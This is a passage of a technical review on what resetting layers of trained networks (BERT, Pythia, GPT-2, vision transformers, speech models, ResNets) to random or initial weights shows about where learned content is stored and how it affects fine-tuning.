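B is a penalty that grows with the number of weights. It doesn't count the reset weights because they are random numbers chosen without reference to the data, provided that the experimenter chose which layers to reset before looking at the data. The formula assumes that the whole fraction ρ is reset at once, so layers that are robust only when reset one at a time don't lower the penalty. Zhang, Bengio and Singer add that bounds based on counting weights are usually too loose to be informative for deep networks.

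### Vision transformers and GPT-2

The original 2019 paper covered only image classifiers without attention. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the 2022 journal version by Zhang, Bengio and Singer extends the finding to transformers, including vision transformers, and to a language dataset of about a billion words.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* gives the clearest comparison of layers at different depths in a transformer. The researchers used ViT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures, and a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the feed-forward part of one layer new random weights, left everything else unchanged and tested the model without retraining it. Resetting the first layer did by far the most damage in both models. Resetting other layers did much less, and the damage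 tended to be greater in the middle than near the output.

Those results suggest that a transformer can best spare its upper layers. But the test left each layer's attention intact, and a reset near the output does less harm partly because few layers come after it. Deleting layers shows some of the same pattern. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when single layers of language models were deleted, only the first proved crucial. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that vision transformers are robust to the removal of almost any single layer. Their later layers produce very similar outputs but still play an important part in classification.

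Resetting a single feed-forward layer can also do substantial damage. The mixture-of-experts researchers reset one arbitrary layer in models for several text datasets. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 76.6% on AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and from 93.8% to 87.5% on DBpedia (sorting encyclopedia entries). They describe the damage on their text datasets as relatively modest, with losses rising by about 0.1 to 0.3. But on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the loss rose from 4.52 to 6.97, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 92 to more than 1,000.

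In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to pick out names in text, then randomised individual parts of it. Like the mixture-of-experts researchers, they attributed the model's resilience to residual connections.

### Speech models

In one study of speech recognition, resetting upper layers caused more errors than resetting lower ones. Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, studied Conformers, which are transformers with added convolutional parts. They trained three sizes, with about 10, 31 and 119 million weights, on 960 hours of transcribed speech. They then reset each of the 16 or 17 layers in the encoder, the part that processes the sound, and counted the errors in the transcripts.

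All three sizes had robust layers, and the larger models had more of them. In the largest, several layers could be reset to fresh random weights while the error rate stayed close to that of the intact model. Zhou and colleagues trained each size five times from scratch, and the results varied least between runs in the largest model. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found the same relation between robustness and spare capacity in image networks. Re-initialisation usually did only slightly less damage than re-randomisation, as we would expect in a network with residual connections around each part of a layer.

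Higher layers were more likely to be critical, and their attention weights had moved further from their starting values. Early in training, the robust layers were scattered more widely through the network, and the division into robust and critical layers became distinct only later. A transformer layer is therefore not expendable just because it is near the output. What the layers have to do probably matters too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

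Zhou and colleagues also found that the largest Conformer was much less robust to resets with batch normalisation than with group normalisation, which rescales groups of features within a single example. This is likely because batch normalisation keeps using average signal sizes stored during training, which no longer match a layer's signals once its weights are random. Group normalisation, like the normalisation in standard transformers, uses the size of the current signal, so it can adjust immediately.

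To test their ranking in practice, the researchers continued training a related Conformer on short recordings and left out half the units in selected layers to save computation. The word error rate was 7.3% when they thinned the four most critical layers and 6.6% when they thinned the four most robust ones, although thinning the robust layers removed slightly more weights. The layers that were robust to resetting therefore also mattered less for further training. Thinning every layer by 20% also gave 6.6%, so choosing robust layers removed slightly more weights than even thinning but did not improve accuracy.

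### Pythia and other language models

In Pythia-1B, whose starting weights are public, Mason-Williams and colleagues reset one matrix at a time and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly on WikiText-103. The intact model managed 47.7%. The averages over the model's 16 blocks were as follows:

| Matrix reset | Accuracy, re-initialised | Accuracy, re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
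| Attention, input side (queries, keys and values) | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Attention, output side | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 41.1% | 41.0% |

Mason-Williams and colleagues write that accuracy is typically preserved. That seems generous for a drop of five or six points from 47.7%, and more so for the first feed-forward matrix, where the model lost almost a third of its correct predictions. The standard error they report for that matrix implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between blocks, so resetting it must have done far less harm in some blocks than in others. The averages pool all 16 blocks, so they don't show whether the upper blocks were the ones where resetting did less harm.

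It is unclear why the first feed-forward matrix matters so much more than the second. The reason may be that the first matrix determines which inner units switch on, and the second turns those units into additions to the residual stream. If so, a block with only its first matrix randomized would still make trained, meaningful additions but at the wrong moments, while randomizing only the second would make the additions mostly noise. Resetting part of a block could then do more damage than resetting all of it, so we shouldn't estimate the damage from a whole-block reset by adding up the damage from resetting each matrix.

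In Pythia, it hardly mattered whether weights were reset to their starting values or to fresh random ones. The largest gap in the table is about one point, compared with more than 80 points for most layers of the digit network. Pythia's upper layers evidently don't rely on the particular random numbers a lower matrix started with. The gap is small compared with the variation between blocks, though Mason-Williams and colleagues treat it as meaningful.

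They also re-randomised GPT-2, GPT-2 Large, a vision transformer and ResNet-34 one matrix at a time, using ten new random draws for each matrix. Many resets had a negligible effect on the two language models, and many left the vision transformer close to its original accuracy of 79.1%. A large share of the resets to ResNet-34 left it little better than guessing. ResNet-34 also has residual connections, so they don't guarantee robustness. It normally uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain its poor results.

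Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often each altered model made the same prediction as the original. In Pythia, accuracy and agreement rose and fell together across the resets, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so resets that preserved accuracy mostly preserved the model's predictions too. The correlation was weaker in GPT-2, at 0.75. Neither figure is much evidence about rare facts.

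Mason-Williams and colleagues ran all these resets to test a claim that one can judge how well a layer is trained from its weights alone. The claim relies on a measure called alpha, which describes the distribution of the strengths with which a matrix stretches its inputs. Its proponents regard values from 2 to 6 as a sign of good training. Pythia's matrices had an average alpha of 4.8 before any reset. The reset matrices averaged between 22 and 34, and none fell in the 2 to 6 range, even where the model still worked. In the digit networks, some layers had alpha values near 5 after a re-randomisation that had reduced the network to guessing. About 17% of untrained matrices of the same size also fell in that range. Alpha therefore can't identify the layers whose training a network needs.

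In all these experiments, the replacement weights contain nothing from training. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify medical images, then reset one layer at a time to its pretrained weights instead of untrained ones. A layer that can be reset this way with little loss of performance may still contain a lot of learned content, because the reset undoes only what fine-tuning changed. From this and several other tests, they concluded that vision transformers reuse pretrained features mainly in their early layers, whereas convolutional networks reuse them more evenly throughout.

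## How many pretrained layers does a transformer need for fine-tuning?

A network that is trained further after a reset can learn replacements for what it lost, so the number of pretrained layers it needs depends on the task and the amount of training data. Researchers usually measure this number by keeping the first n layers of a trained network, filling the rest with random weights, and training the result on a new task.

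In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reset the upper layers of eight-layer convolutional networks. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained one network on each set. For every n from 1 to 7, they then kept the first n layers of one network, randomly reinitialized the rest, and trained on the other set of classes. In some runs they froze the kept layers, and in others they trained the whole network.

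As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also retrained some networks on their original task. They froze the first n layers, gave the rest random weights, and trained those on the same pictures. With one or two frozen layers, the networks got back to their original accuracy of 62.5%. With three to six they fell short, most of all with four or five. The researchers concluded that neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other during the original training, in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The drop in accuracy disappeared when all the layers trained together. So a poor score after a reset can come from separating layers that had adapted to each other, even if the remaining layers still contain everything they learned.

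In the runs that trained the whole network on new classes, keeping any number of pretrained layers gave better accuracy than starting from scratch. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, rising to 2.1 points when five or more layers were kept. With this much data, keeping one pretrained layer worked nearly as well as keeping seven.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one (guessing gives 50%). With 5,000 training images, the pretrained network scored 94.6% and one trained from random weights scored 92.2%. With 100,000 images, the scores were 96.0% and 95.9%.

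They also kept different numbers of the lowest pretrained layers and timed the training. Keeping the first layer gave the largest single gain in speed, but with 5,000 images it raised the AUC only from 92.2% to 92.9%, less than a third of the full gain. Measuring only speed would therefore have overstated the first layer's contribution. Hand-designed edge filters in that layer worked as well as the pretrained ones, so what it had learned was easy to replace.

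### Resetting BERT from the top down

After resetting all the layers above layer k in BERT-Base (the 12-layer version, with 110 million weights), Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on one of three English tasks:

- SST-2: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QNLI: decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question.
- CoLA: decide whether a sentence is acceptable English.

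The experiments used random samples of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training examples from each task, except that CoLA has only 8,500 examples and so has no 50,000-example run. Using the same sample sizes across tasks separates the effect of the task from the effect of dataset size.

The paper gives the scores only as graphs, so the evidence is mainly in where each curve rises. With large samples, the early layers provided much of the benefit of pretraining. With 500 examples, on every task except SST-2, keeping only the early layers helped much less, and the model depended more on the pretrained middle and upper layers.

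Tamkin and colleagues suggest that with enough data, fine-tuning can produce a substitute for the pretrained weights in the middle and upper layers, whereas with little data the network depends on those weights. The runs also differed greatly in how much training they involved. With batches of eight examples, five passes over 500 examples gave the model only about 300 updates, while three passes over 50,000 gave it almost 19,000.

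The random layers may also have interfered with fine-tuning. If k is 4, the eight random layers contain about 57 million weights. The residual connections allow the model to ignore these layers, but it has to learn to do so, and 300 updates may be too few. In that case, the pretrained upper layers would be better than random ones partly because they pass on a usable signal, whether or not they contain anything specific to the task.

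A model can depend more on its upper layers without every one of them helping. Zhang and colleagues improved the 24-layer BERT's results on small datasets by resetting a few of its top layers. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports a similar result for the speech model wav2vec 2.0, where resetting the final one to three layers helped most when there were only ten minutes of training speech. These resets left most of the network pretrained, while the BERT-Base experiment extended them to the bottom of the network.

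Tamkin and colleagues ran 50 trials for each k with 500 examples, but only three with the larger samples. A 95% confidence interval from three trials extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, so small differences between neighbouring values of k mean little. The change in the overall shape of the curves is better evidence than any exact number of layers.

### Which of BERT's layers matter?

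Tamkin and colleagues also reset each group of three consecutive layers, or reset every layer except those three, to separate the effect of the number of random layers from the effect of their position. They used 5,000 examples and ten trials for each test.

Early layers were generally more useful than late ones, but the tasks differed a lot. For QNLI, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers. Performance on SST-2 dropped especially when the middle layers were random, while for CoLA the effects were spread more evenly across layers. Since all three tasks used the same pretrained model and the same number of examples, the differences must come from the tasks. A layer that adds little to QNLI may still contain content that helps with judging the film reviews in SST-2.

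Tamkin and colleagues found that resetting only one layer had little effect on any task, except when they reset the first layer and fine-tuned on CoLA. They suggest two explanations. Neighbouring layers may contain redundant information, so the others can make up for the reset one. Or the layers on either side may make the reset layer easy to relearn, because the layer below still supplies its usual input and the layer above still works best with a particular kind of output. In the second case, the reset layer could have contained a lot of useful content that fine-tuning quickly rebuilt. Three consecutive reset layers have fewer such constraints, because the middle one has no trained neighbour.

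They also shuffled the order of all 12 layers before fine-tuning, keeping each layer's pretrained weights. On average, the shuffled models did little better than models with random layers. Ten orders ranked similarly across the tasks, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83, so some orders were consistently better than others.

The shuffling result suggests that a layer's weights are useful mostly in combination with the layers around it. If pretraining mainly gave each layer a good starting point for further training, regardless of its position, shuffling should have preserved much of the benefit. Lad and colleagues had found that language models still worked fairly well after two neighbouring layers were swapped, but shuffling the whole stack moves many layers far from where they were trained. The same weights can be valuable in one position and nearly useless in another, so it is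 hard to assign each layer a fixed amount of content.

### Why do probes and resets disagree?

Probing is another way to look for useful content. The researcher freezes the network and trains a small classifier to do a task using the activations from one layer. Tamkin and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words in the text and used a linear classifier, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained these probes on the full datasets for up to 40 epochs.

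When Tamkin and colleagues kept the early pretrained layers and reset all the others, the fine-tuned model did much better than one with no pretrained layers. The early layers were therefore useful for fine-tuning, even though the probes did little better than chance at each of the first six layers on all three tasks.

A probe uses only a layer's output, so it works only if a linear classifier can extract the answer from that output. Fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights, which can compute something useful even if the answer isn't yet easy to extract. For example, an early layer might identify which noun a verb belongs to. A linear classifier given the average of that layer's outputs over the sentence couldn't use this to judge whether the sentence is acceptable, but later layers could. Fine-tuning can also change the early weights, so they may be useful because they are close to good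 weights for the task.

The probes may also have been weak. Their near-chance accuracy on film reviews is surprisingly low, since even counting favourable and unfavourable words does much better. A stronger probe might have detected more information in the first six layers, which would narrow the disagreement.

With 500 training examples, the reset results looked more like the probe results. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on little data is closer to probing because the pretrained weights hardly have time to change. If so, a probe is a reasonable guide to what a model can use immediately, but not to what helps it learn when data is plentiful.

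*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a related mismatch in fine-tuned versions of Pythia and of Mamba, a language model without attention. The experimenters trained a probe at each layer, then erased from the residual stream the one direction the probe relied on. On a task about nested brackets, the erasure did the most damage at layer 7 in Pythia (layers 0 to 11) and layer 19 in Mamba (layers 0 to 23), in both cases before the layer where the probe was most accurate. In Mamba, the damage fell from 46.3 points at layer 19 to 0.7 at layer 23, while the probe's accuracy rose to 99.0%.

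The upper layers can contain a very readable copy of the answer along a direction that the model hardly uses. This doesn't prove that the model can do without the information, because other directions may carry it too, and according to the paper's subtitle, such erasures should not be read as tests of necessity. Erasure also differs from a reset because it leaves all the weights in place. But the result is another reason not to treat a probe's best layer as the place where the network's ability is stored.

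### Content that fine-tuning cannot replace

If fine-tuning can rebuild lost content, one way to detect the loss is to test something the fine-tuning data doesn't teach. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. A user can fine-tune this model on a task in English and then use it for the same task in other languages, without training it on examples in those languages.

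Muller and colleagues reset two neighbouring layers to random weights, fine-tuned the whole model in one language, and tested it in that language and 17 others. The table shows the changes in score after fine-tuning in English, averaged over five runs. Parsing means identifying the grammatical links between words, and name recognition means picking out names of people, places and organisations.

| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, other languages | Names, English | Names, other languages |
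|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 88.98 | 53.23 | 83.30 | 64.17 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 | −2.66 | −8.28 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 | −2.14 | −5.09 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 | −1.43 | −3.07 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Resetting the first two layers lowered parsing scores by less than a point in English but by almost 16 points in the other languages, so a test in English alone would make these layers seem unimportant. The English training examples could repair the model's English, but they contained nothing from which it could relearn how other languages correspond to English.

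Muller and colleagues tested English-trained parsers on other kinds of English and on French to check whether the lower layers help with unfamiliar text in general. Resetting the two lowest layers lowered parsing scores by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 points on French sentences translated from the English test set. The loss on French therefore came mostly from the change of language rather than a change of subject or style.

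They also compared the model's internal activations for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The similarity increased up to about layer 5 and then declined, and resetting the lower layers reduced it. They concluded from this that the lower part of the model brings the languages into a common form, which the upper part uses to do the task.

The small losses from resetting the top two layers are more informative here than in an English-only test. If those layers had contained something essential for parsing Russian or Hindi, English examples probably couldn't have restored it. Across all tasks and training languages, resetting them changed scores by between −1.29 and +1.00 points. But Muller and colleagues reset only two layers at a time in these runs, and their tasks tested grammar and names. The top layers could still contain facts or skills that such tasks don't require.

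### Vision transformers and the size of the weights

Random weights differ from pretrained ones in size as well as pattern. If pretraining has raised the typical weight in a layer from 0.02 to 0.05, resetting the layer to its original distribution removes what it learned but also shrinks its outputs by a factor of about 2.5. The smaller outputs can change how fast the network learns, even if the old pattern was useless for the new task.

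Pretrained weights can help through their learned patterns or simply through their mean and variance. To separate these effects, Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 retinal images, starting from random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. These matched weights gave an AUC of 94.4%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary random weights and 94.8% for pretrained weights, so nearly three quarters of the gain didn't require any pretrained pattern. Matched weights also made training faster.

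Neyshabur and colleagues found a similar split between accuracy and speed. They cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but preserves pixel values. As the blocks got smaller, pretraining improved accuracy less on photographs and clip art, but it still sped up training. Quick recovery after a reset is therefore weak evidence about learned patterns unless the experiment controls for the size of the weights.

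Matsoukas and colleagues used the same control on vision transformers. Their main model was DeiT-S, which has 12 layers and 22 million weights. After pretraining on ImageNet, they fine-tuned it on five sets of medical images. The *Appendix for What makes transfer learning work for medical images* also describes a version consisting of only the first five pretrained layers. Scoring methods differ by dataset, but 1 is a perfect score in every row.

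| Images | Ordinary random | Matched random | Pretrained | First five pretrained layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (3,662) | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Skin (about 25,000) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

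In the transformer, matching the mean and variance of the pretrained weights gave less than a fifth of the gain on the retinal and skin images and no gain on the other three datasets, so the benefit came mostly from the pattern of the pretrained weights. In ResNet-50, by contrast, matched weights gave nearly all of a small gain on the lymph node images, scoring 0.959, compared with 0.948 for ordinary random weights and 0.960 for pretrained ones.

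To find out which layers supplied the benefit of pretraining, Matsoukas and colleagues kept the pretrained weights up to a given layer and gave all the layers above it matched random weights. DeiT-S improved sharply as they kept more of the early layers. They also measured how well its internal features separated the classes, by comparing each test image with the most similar training images. This separation stopped improving once about half of the layers were pretrained. In ResNet-50, the benefit increased more evenly with the number of pretrained layers on small datasets and hardly increased on the large ones.

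This experiment isolates the pattern in the upper layers better than the BERT experiment does. Tamkin and colleagues reset layers using BERT's original starting distribution, which also changed the size of the weights. Their test of shuffling the layers partly addresses this objection, because it preserved every weight and still removed most of the benefit. But shuffling also moved each layer's typical weight size to a new position, so it isn't a perfect control.

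Matsoukas and colleagues also tested where the partly random transformers changed most during fine-tuning by resetting one layer at a time to its weights from just before fine-tuning. The layers where this did the most harm were often at the boundary between the pretrained and random parts. Much of the relearning apparently happened there, and resetting the layers further up to their random weights did little harm. This fits with what Yosinski and colleagues found when they separated layers that had adapted to each other, though here fine-tuning could correct the mismatch because it trained all the layers.

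The five-layer model helps address the earlier concern that random layers might interfere. It had no upper layers to relearn anything or disturb the signal, and it matched the full model on four of the five datasets, including the retinal images, which had fewer than 4,000 examples. These tasks didn't need the seven upper layers, either for their pretrained content or for extra capacity. Those layers may still have contained much that was useful for distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which none of the medical tasks required.

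Matching the mean and variance leaves some factors other than useful visual features uncontrolled. Yu and Guth (2026) show this in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, where they trained a small convolutional network to give random labels to pictures, then retrained it on new random labels. The first round of training made the second faster. When they reset everything except the last layer, much of the speedup remained. But the last layer's weights had grown almost 24-fold in overall size, and scaling them back to their initial size removed the layer's entire contribution.

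The convolutional layers still helped after the same correction, so Yu and Guth looked for a subtler property. They kept each layer's covariance, which describes the combinations of inputs its units tend to respond to most strongly, and randomised the rest of its structure. Part of the gain survived after they realigned the layers with one another, although it levelled off with longer pretraining. Random weights with a matched mean and variance lose this covariance, so the gap that Matsoukas and colleagues measured may include some benefit from covariance as well as from the exact features the pretrained network had learned.

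### Smaller parts than a layer

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers that were pretrained on a task's own data and then trained to classify it. On CIFAR-10, this pretraining raised a one-layer model's accuracy on held-out images from 48% to 60%. Copying only the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each position pays to every other, was enough to get the full benefit in one layer. The rest of the layer could start from random weights. The benefit of keeping a pretrained layer may therefore come from a small part of its weights.

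Depth also mattered. The deepest models in that comparison, with three or four layers, improved from 50% to 72% on CIFAR-10. When pretrained on a different dataset, Pathfinder, they reached only 57%, while the one-layer model still reached 56%. The extra benefit of depth evidently depended on suitable pretraining data, so the number of pretrained layers is informative only if we also know what they were trained on.

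*Breaking the Scale Barrier* (2026) divides pretrained weights by frequency instead of by layer, separating gradual variations in the weights from rapid ones. The gradual variations changed less during fine-tuning. The paper hypothesizes that they encode general knowledge of language, while the rapid ones adapt to particular tasks. Weights can also stay the same because a task doesn't use them, so their stability is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. But if it is right, much of the general knowledge could be spread across many layers, and resetting whole layers would be a poor way to locate it.

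## Why can resetting the top layers improve a fine-tuned model?

Zhang and colleagues got better average scores by replacing the pretrained weights in BERT's top layers with random ones before fine-tuning. This should have made little difference if those layers had merely lacked useful content, so the pretrained weights must have been hindering fine-tuning. The cause could be what those layers compute or how they respond to further training.

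### The BERT results

Zhang and colleagues reset the top blocks of the 24-layer BERT along with its pooler, a small output unit that turns the vector of a special token at the start of the text into a summary of the whole text. For each dataset, they tried resetting one to six blocks, chose the number with the best average validation score, and scored the models on separate test examples. Each average covers 20 runs with different random seeds.

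The standard recipe was three epochs of fine-tuning. In a second comparison, both models trained for longer, with the number of steps chosen for each dataset from a range that went up to 3,200. The table gives averages and standard deviations for some of the datasets, and "1,000" marks those cut down to 1,000 training examples.

| Dataset | Intact, 3 epochs | Top reset, 3 epochs | Intact, longer | Top reset, longer |
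|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |
| CoLA (1,000) | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 47.6 ± 1.8 | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 48.4 ± 2.1 |
| MRPC (1,000) | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| QQP (1,000) | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| MNLI (1,000) | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

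The biggest gain was on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Always giving the most common answer would score about 32%. After three epochs, the intact model scored 52.2% and the partly reset one 66.4%. But the intact model reached 67.5% when it trained longer, so the extra steps helped it slightly more than the reset had. The remaining gap of 1.3 points is too large to be explained by differences between seeds.

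On CoLA, the order reversed with longer training, but the difference was much smaller than the spread between runs. The largest remaining gap was 2.2 points on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Resetting the top layers therefore mostly made fine-tuning faster, and on a few datasets it also seems to have improved the final result.

The RTE result is less certain than one might expect from 20 runs. The test set has only 139 sentence pairs, so a gain of 3.1 points is about four more correct answers. All 20 runs used the same pairs, so averaging over seeds can't remove the effect of which pairs happened to be in the test set. The MNLI test set is much larger, with about 9,800 examples.

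The reset also made the results more consistent. On MNLI the standard deviation fell from 4.2 to 0.6, and in general the worst runs improved more than the best ones. Part of the higher average therefore comes from fewer bad runs.

Bad runs were a known problem with BERT, and Zhang and colleagues traced many of them to the optimiser, Adam, which sizes each step using running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero and are too low at first. The version of Adam commonly used with BERT didn't correct for this, so its early steps were too large. On RTE, 48% of the uncorrected runs scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The reset experiments used the corrected optimiser, so the resets weren't just making up for this fault. The fault still shows how much short fine-tuning depends on its first steps.

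### How far the weights moved

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each block's weights moved from their starting values during fine-tuning. For a reset block, those starting values were random. On RTE, the top blocks' weights generally moved less when they had started from random values, and the training loss fell faster. The researchers took this to mean that the reset had left less work for fine-tuning.

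A rough calculation suggests that the reset blocks stayed largely random. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Three epochs on RTE take about 230 steps, during which the learning rate rises to 0.00002 and falls back to zero, averaging about half its peak. A weight can therefore move by roughly 0.002 in total, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the random values used in the reset. Small coordinated changes across a large matrix can still alter its output a lot, so the blocks may well have learned something useful. But 230 steps seem too few to rebuild most of what pretraining had put there.

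Resetting only the topmost block changed how far weights moved throughout the network. With one or three blocks reset, the weights in the bottom blocks also moved less than in ordinary fine-tuning, but with ten reset, they moved more. Zhang and colleagues call this a trade-off between the bottom and the top of the network.

One likely reason is that resetting ten blocks removes features the task needs. The 14 remaining blocks then have to supply those features in a form that is still usable after passing through the random blocks above. They also have to learn from an error signal that has passed back through those blocks, which probably makes it less informative. The test scores are consistent with this explanation. Resetting some blocks helped more than resetting the pooler alone, but the gains levelled off and could turn into losses as the reset extended to lower blocks. The best number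 of blocks to reset differed between datasets.

The benefit also varied between models. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pretraining, improved on RTE from 78.2 ± 12.1 to 83.5 ± 1.4, and the drop in spread suggests that the reset mainly prevented failed runs. The RTE average fell from 87.1 to 86.1 for ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, and from 84.1 to 83.5 for BART, which learns to repair damaged text. These differences are within the spread, and the models followed different training recipes, several of them much longer than three epochs. Since longer training also reduced the gain in BERT, we can't tell whether the model or the recipe explains the different results.

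### The same reset in a speech model

Wav2vec 2.0 is a speech model pretrained to pick out the true hidden segment of a recording from a set of decoys. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) compared each transformer layer's output with the sound features that enter the first layer. The similarity fell through the lower layers and then rose toward the top, apart from an irregularity in the last two layers. In the 12-layer Base version, the middle layers held the most information about speech sounds and word meanings. The upper layers seem to shift back toward representing the sound itself, which makes sense for a model that has to recognise missing audio.

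Fine-tuning the model to transcribe speech removed this return to the input and changed the top layers most. Pasad and colleagues suspected that those layers were a poor starting point, so they reset one to three of them before fine-tuning. The table shows word error rates in percent, where lower is better. Pasad's 2025 thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, gives the same figures.

| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | Layers reset | Clean recordings, intact → reset | Harder recordings, intact → reset |
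|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

When the model was fine-tuned on ten minutes of speech, the reset removed about a tenth of the errors on clean recordings. With more data it removed far fewer. The researchers chose how many layers to reset by validation score and don't report the spread between repeated runs, so the half-point gains are weak evidence. The ten-minute gain is much larger and, like the gains with BERT, came when there was the least data for fine-tuning.

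### Specialised layers or a poor starting point?

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The top layers may be too specialised for the pretraining objective and compute things the new task doesn't need. Or they may be a poor starting point for optimisation, so that training from them is slow or unstable regardless of what they compute. Both could be true, because a layer tuned closely to one task may be slow to retrain for another.

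Research on speech models supports the specialisation explanation. In tests similar to probing, Pasad compared how well each frozen layer's output served several tasks in several speech models, and the best layer was never one of the top two. Difficulty in retraining the top layers can't explain this, because they stayed frozen. Pasad and colleagues also found that the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 carried more information about a segment's sounds and words when that segment was hidden from the model. Those layers had learned a good deal, but what they had learned was suited to hidden segments, which don't occur in ordinary transcription.

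The BERT results are some evidence against specialisation. An intact BERT trained for longer nearly caught up with the reset one, so a few hundred or a few thousand more steps could fix most of what was wrong with its top layers. This doesn't rule out specialisation, since extra training could also overwrite specialised weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the top layers a higher learning rate than the lower ones. If the only problem were that the top layers needed to change faster, this should have worked about as well as a reset, but its benefits were less consistent.

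Some specialised layers can be adapted without resetting their weights. HuBERT is another 12-layer speech model, and in the thesis Pasad kept its pretrained weights fixed and added small trainable matrices to some of the layers. When the task was to classify what a speaker is doing in a conversation, adding matrices to layers 1, 7, 11 and 12 scored 75.7, compared with 74.8 for fine-tuning the full model. On a second task, even adding them to every layer gave 79.0% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full fine-tuning. The model could therefore do well on the first task with its old top-layer weights in place, though they were perhaps too restrictive for the second.

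I think the evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which the top layers are too specialised to be a good starting point and a short training run gives them too little time to recover.

Researchers could test more directly whether specialisation causes the gain by pretraining the same architecture on the same text with different objectives, then resetting the same number of top layers in each model. If specialisation is the cause, the gain should be larger when the new task is less like pretraining, and it should disappear when the new task just continues pretraining. They could also shuffle the numbers inside each top-layer matrix, which keeps their sizes but destroys the learned pattern. If shuffling helped as much as resetting, the learned pattern was the problem. If only resetting helped, the problem was probably the size of the weights. In each experiment, the intact model would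 need its own best learning rate and training length, or the comparison would partly reflect poorly chosen training settings.

### Repeated resets can improve the lower layers

When resetting the upper layers improves a model, the improvement may be in other layers. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* with a method called later-layer forgetting. (This is a different Zhou from the one who reset layers in speech recognisers.) They trained an image network, reset its later layers to random weights, trained the whole network again, and repeated the cycle. They chose the later layers because networks tend to reach their predictions for difficult examples there, which is also relevant to where memorised examples are stored.

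The main tests used ResNet18 on five datasets with few images per class. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The models in the last two columns received the same amount of training.

| Dataset | First training run only | Ten more rounds, no resets | Ten more rounds, later layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.02 | 66.89 | 70.87 |
| Birds | 58.92 | 70.50 | 72.47 |
| Aircraft | 57.16 | 65.29 | 70.82 |
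| Indoor scenes | 56.04 | 61.29 | 64.40 |
| Dogs | 63.64 | 66.19 | 68.51 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training, but the resets added about two to six points. Resetting the early layers instead of the later ones gave lower accuracy on the flower images than training for the same time without resets. Resetting a fixed part of every layer was also worse than uninterrupted training on all five datasets. Later-layer forgetting improved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, but gave no significant gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

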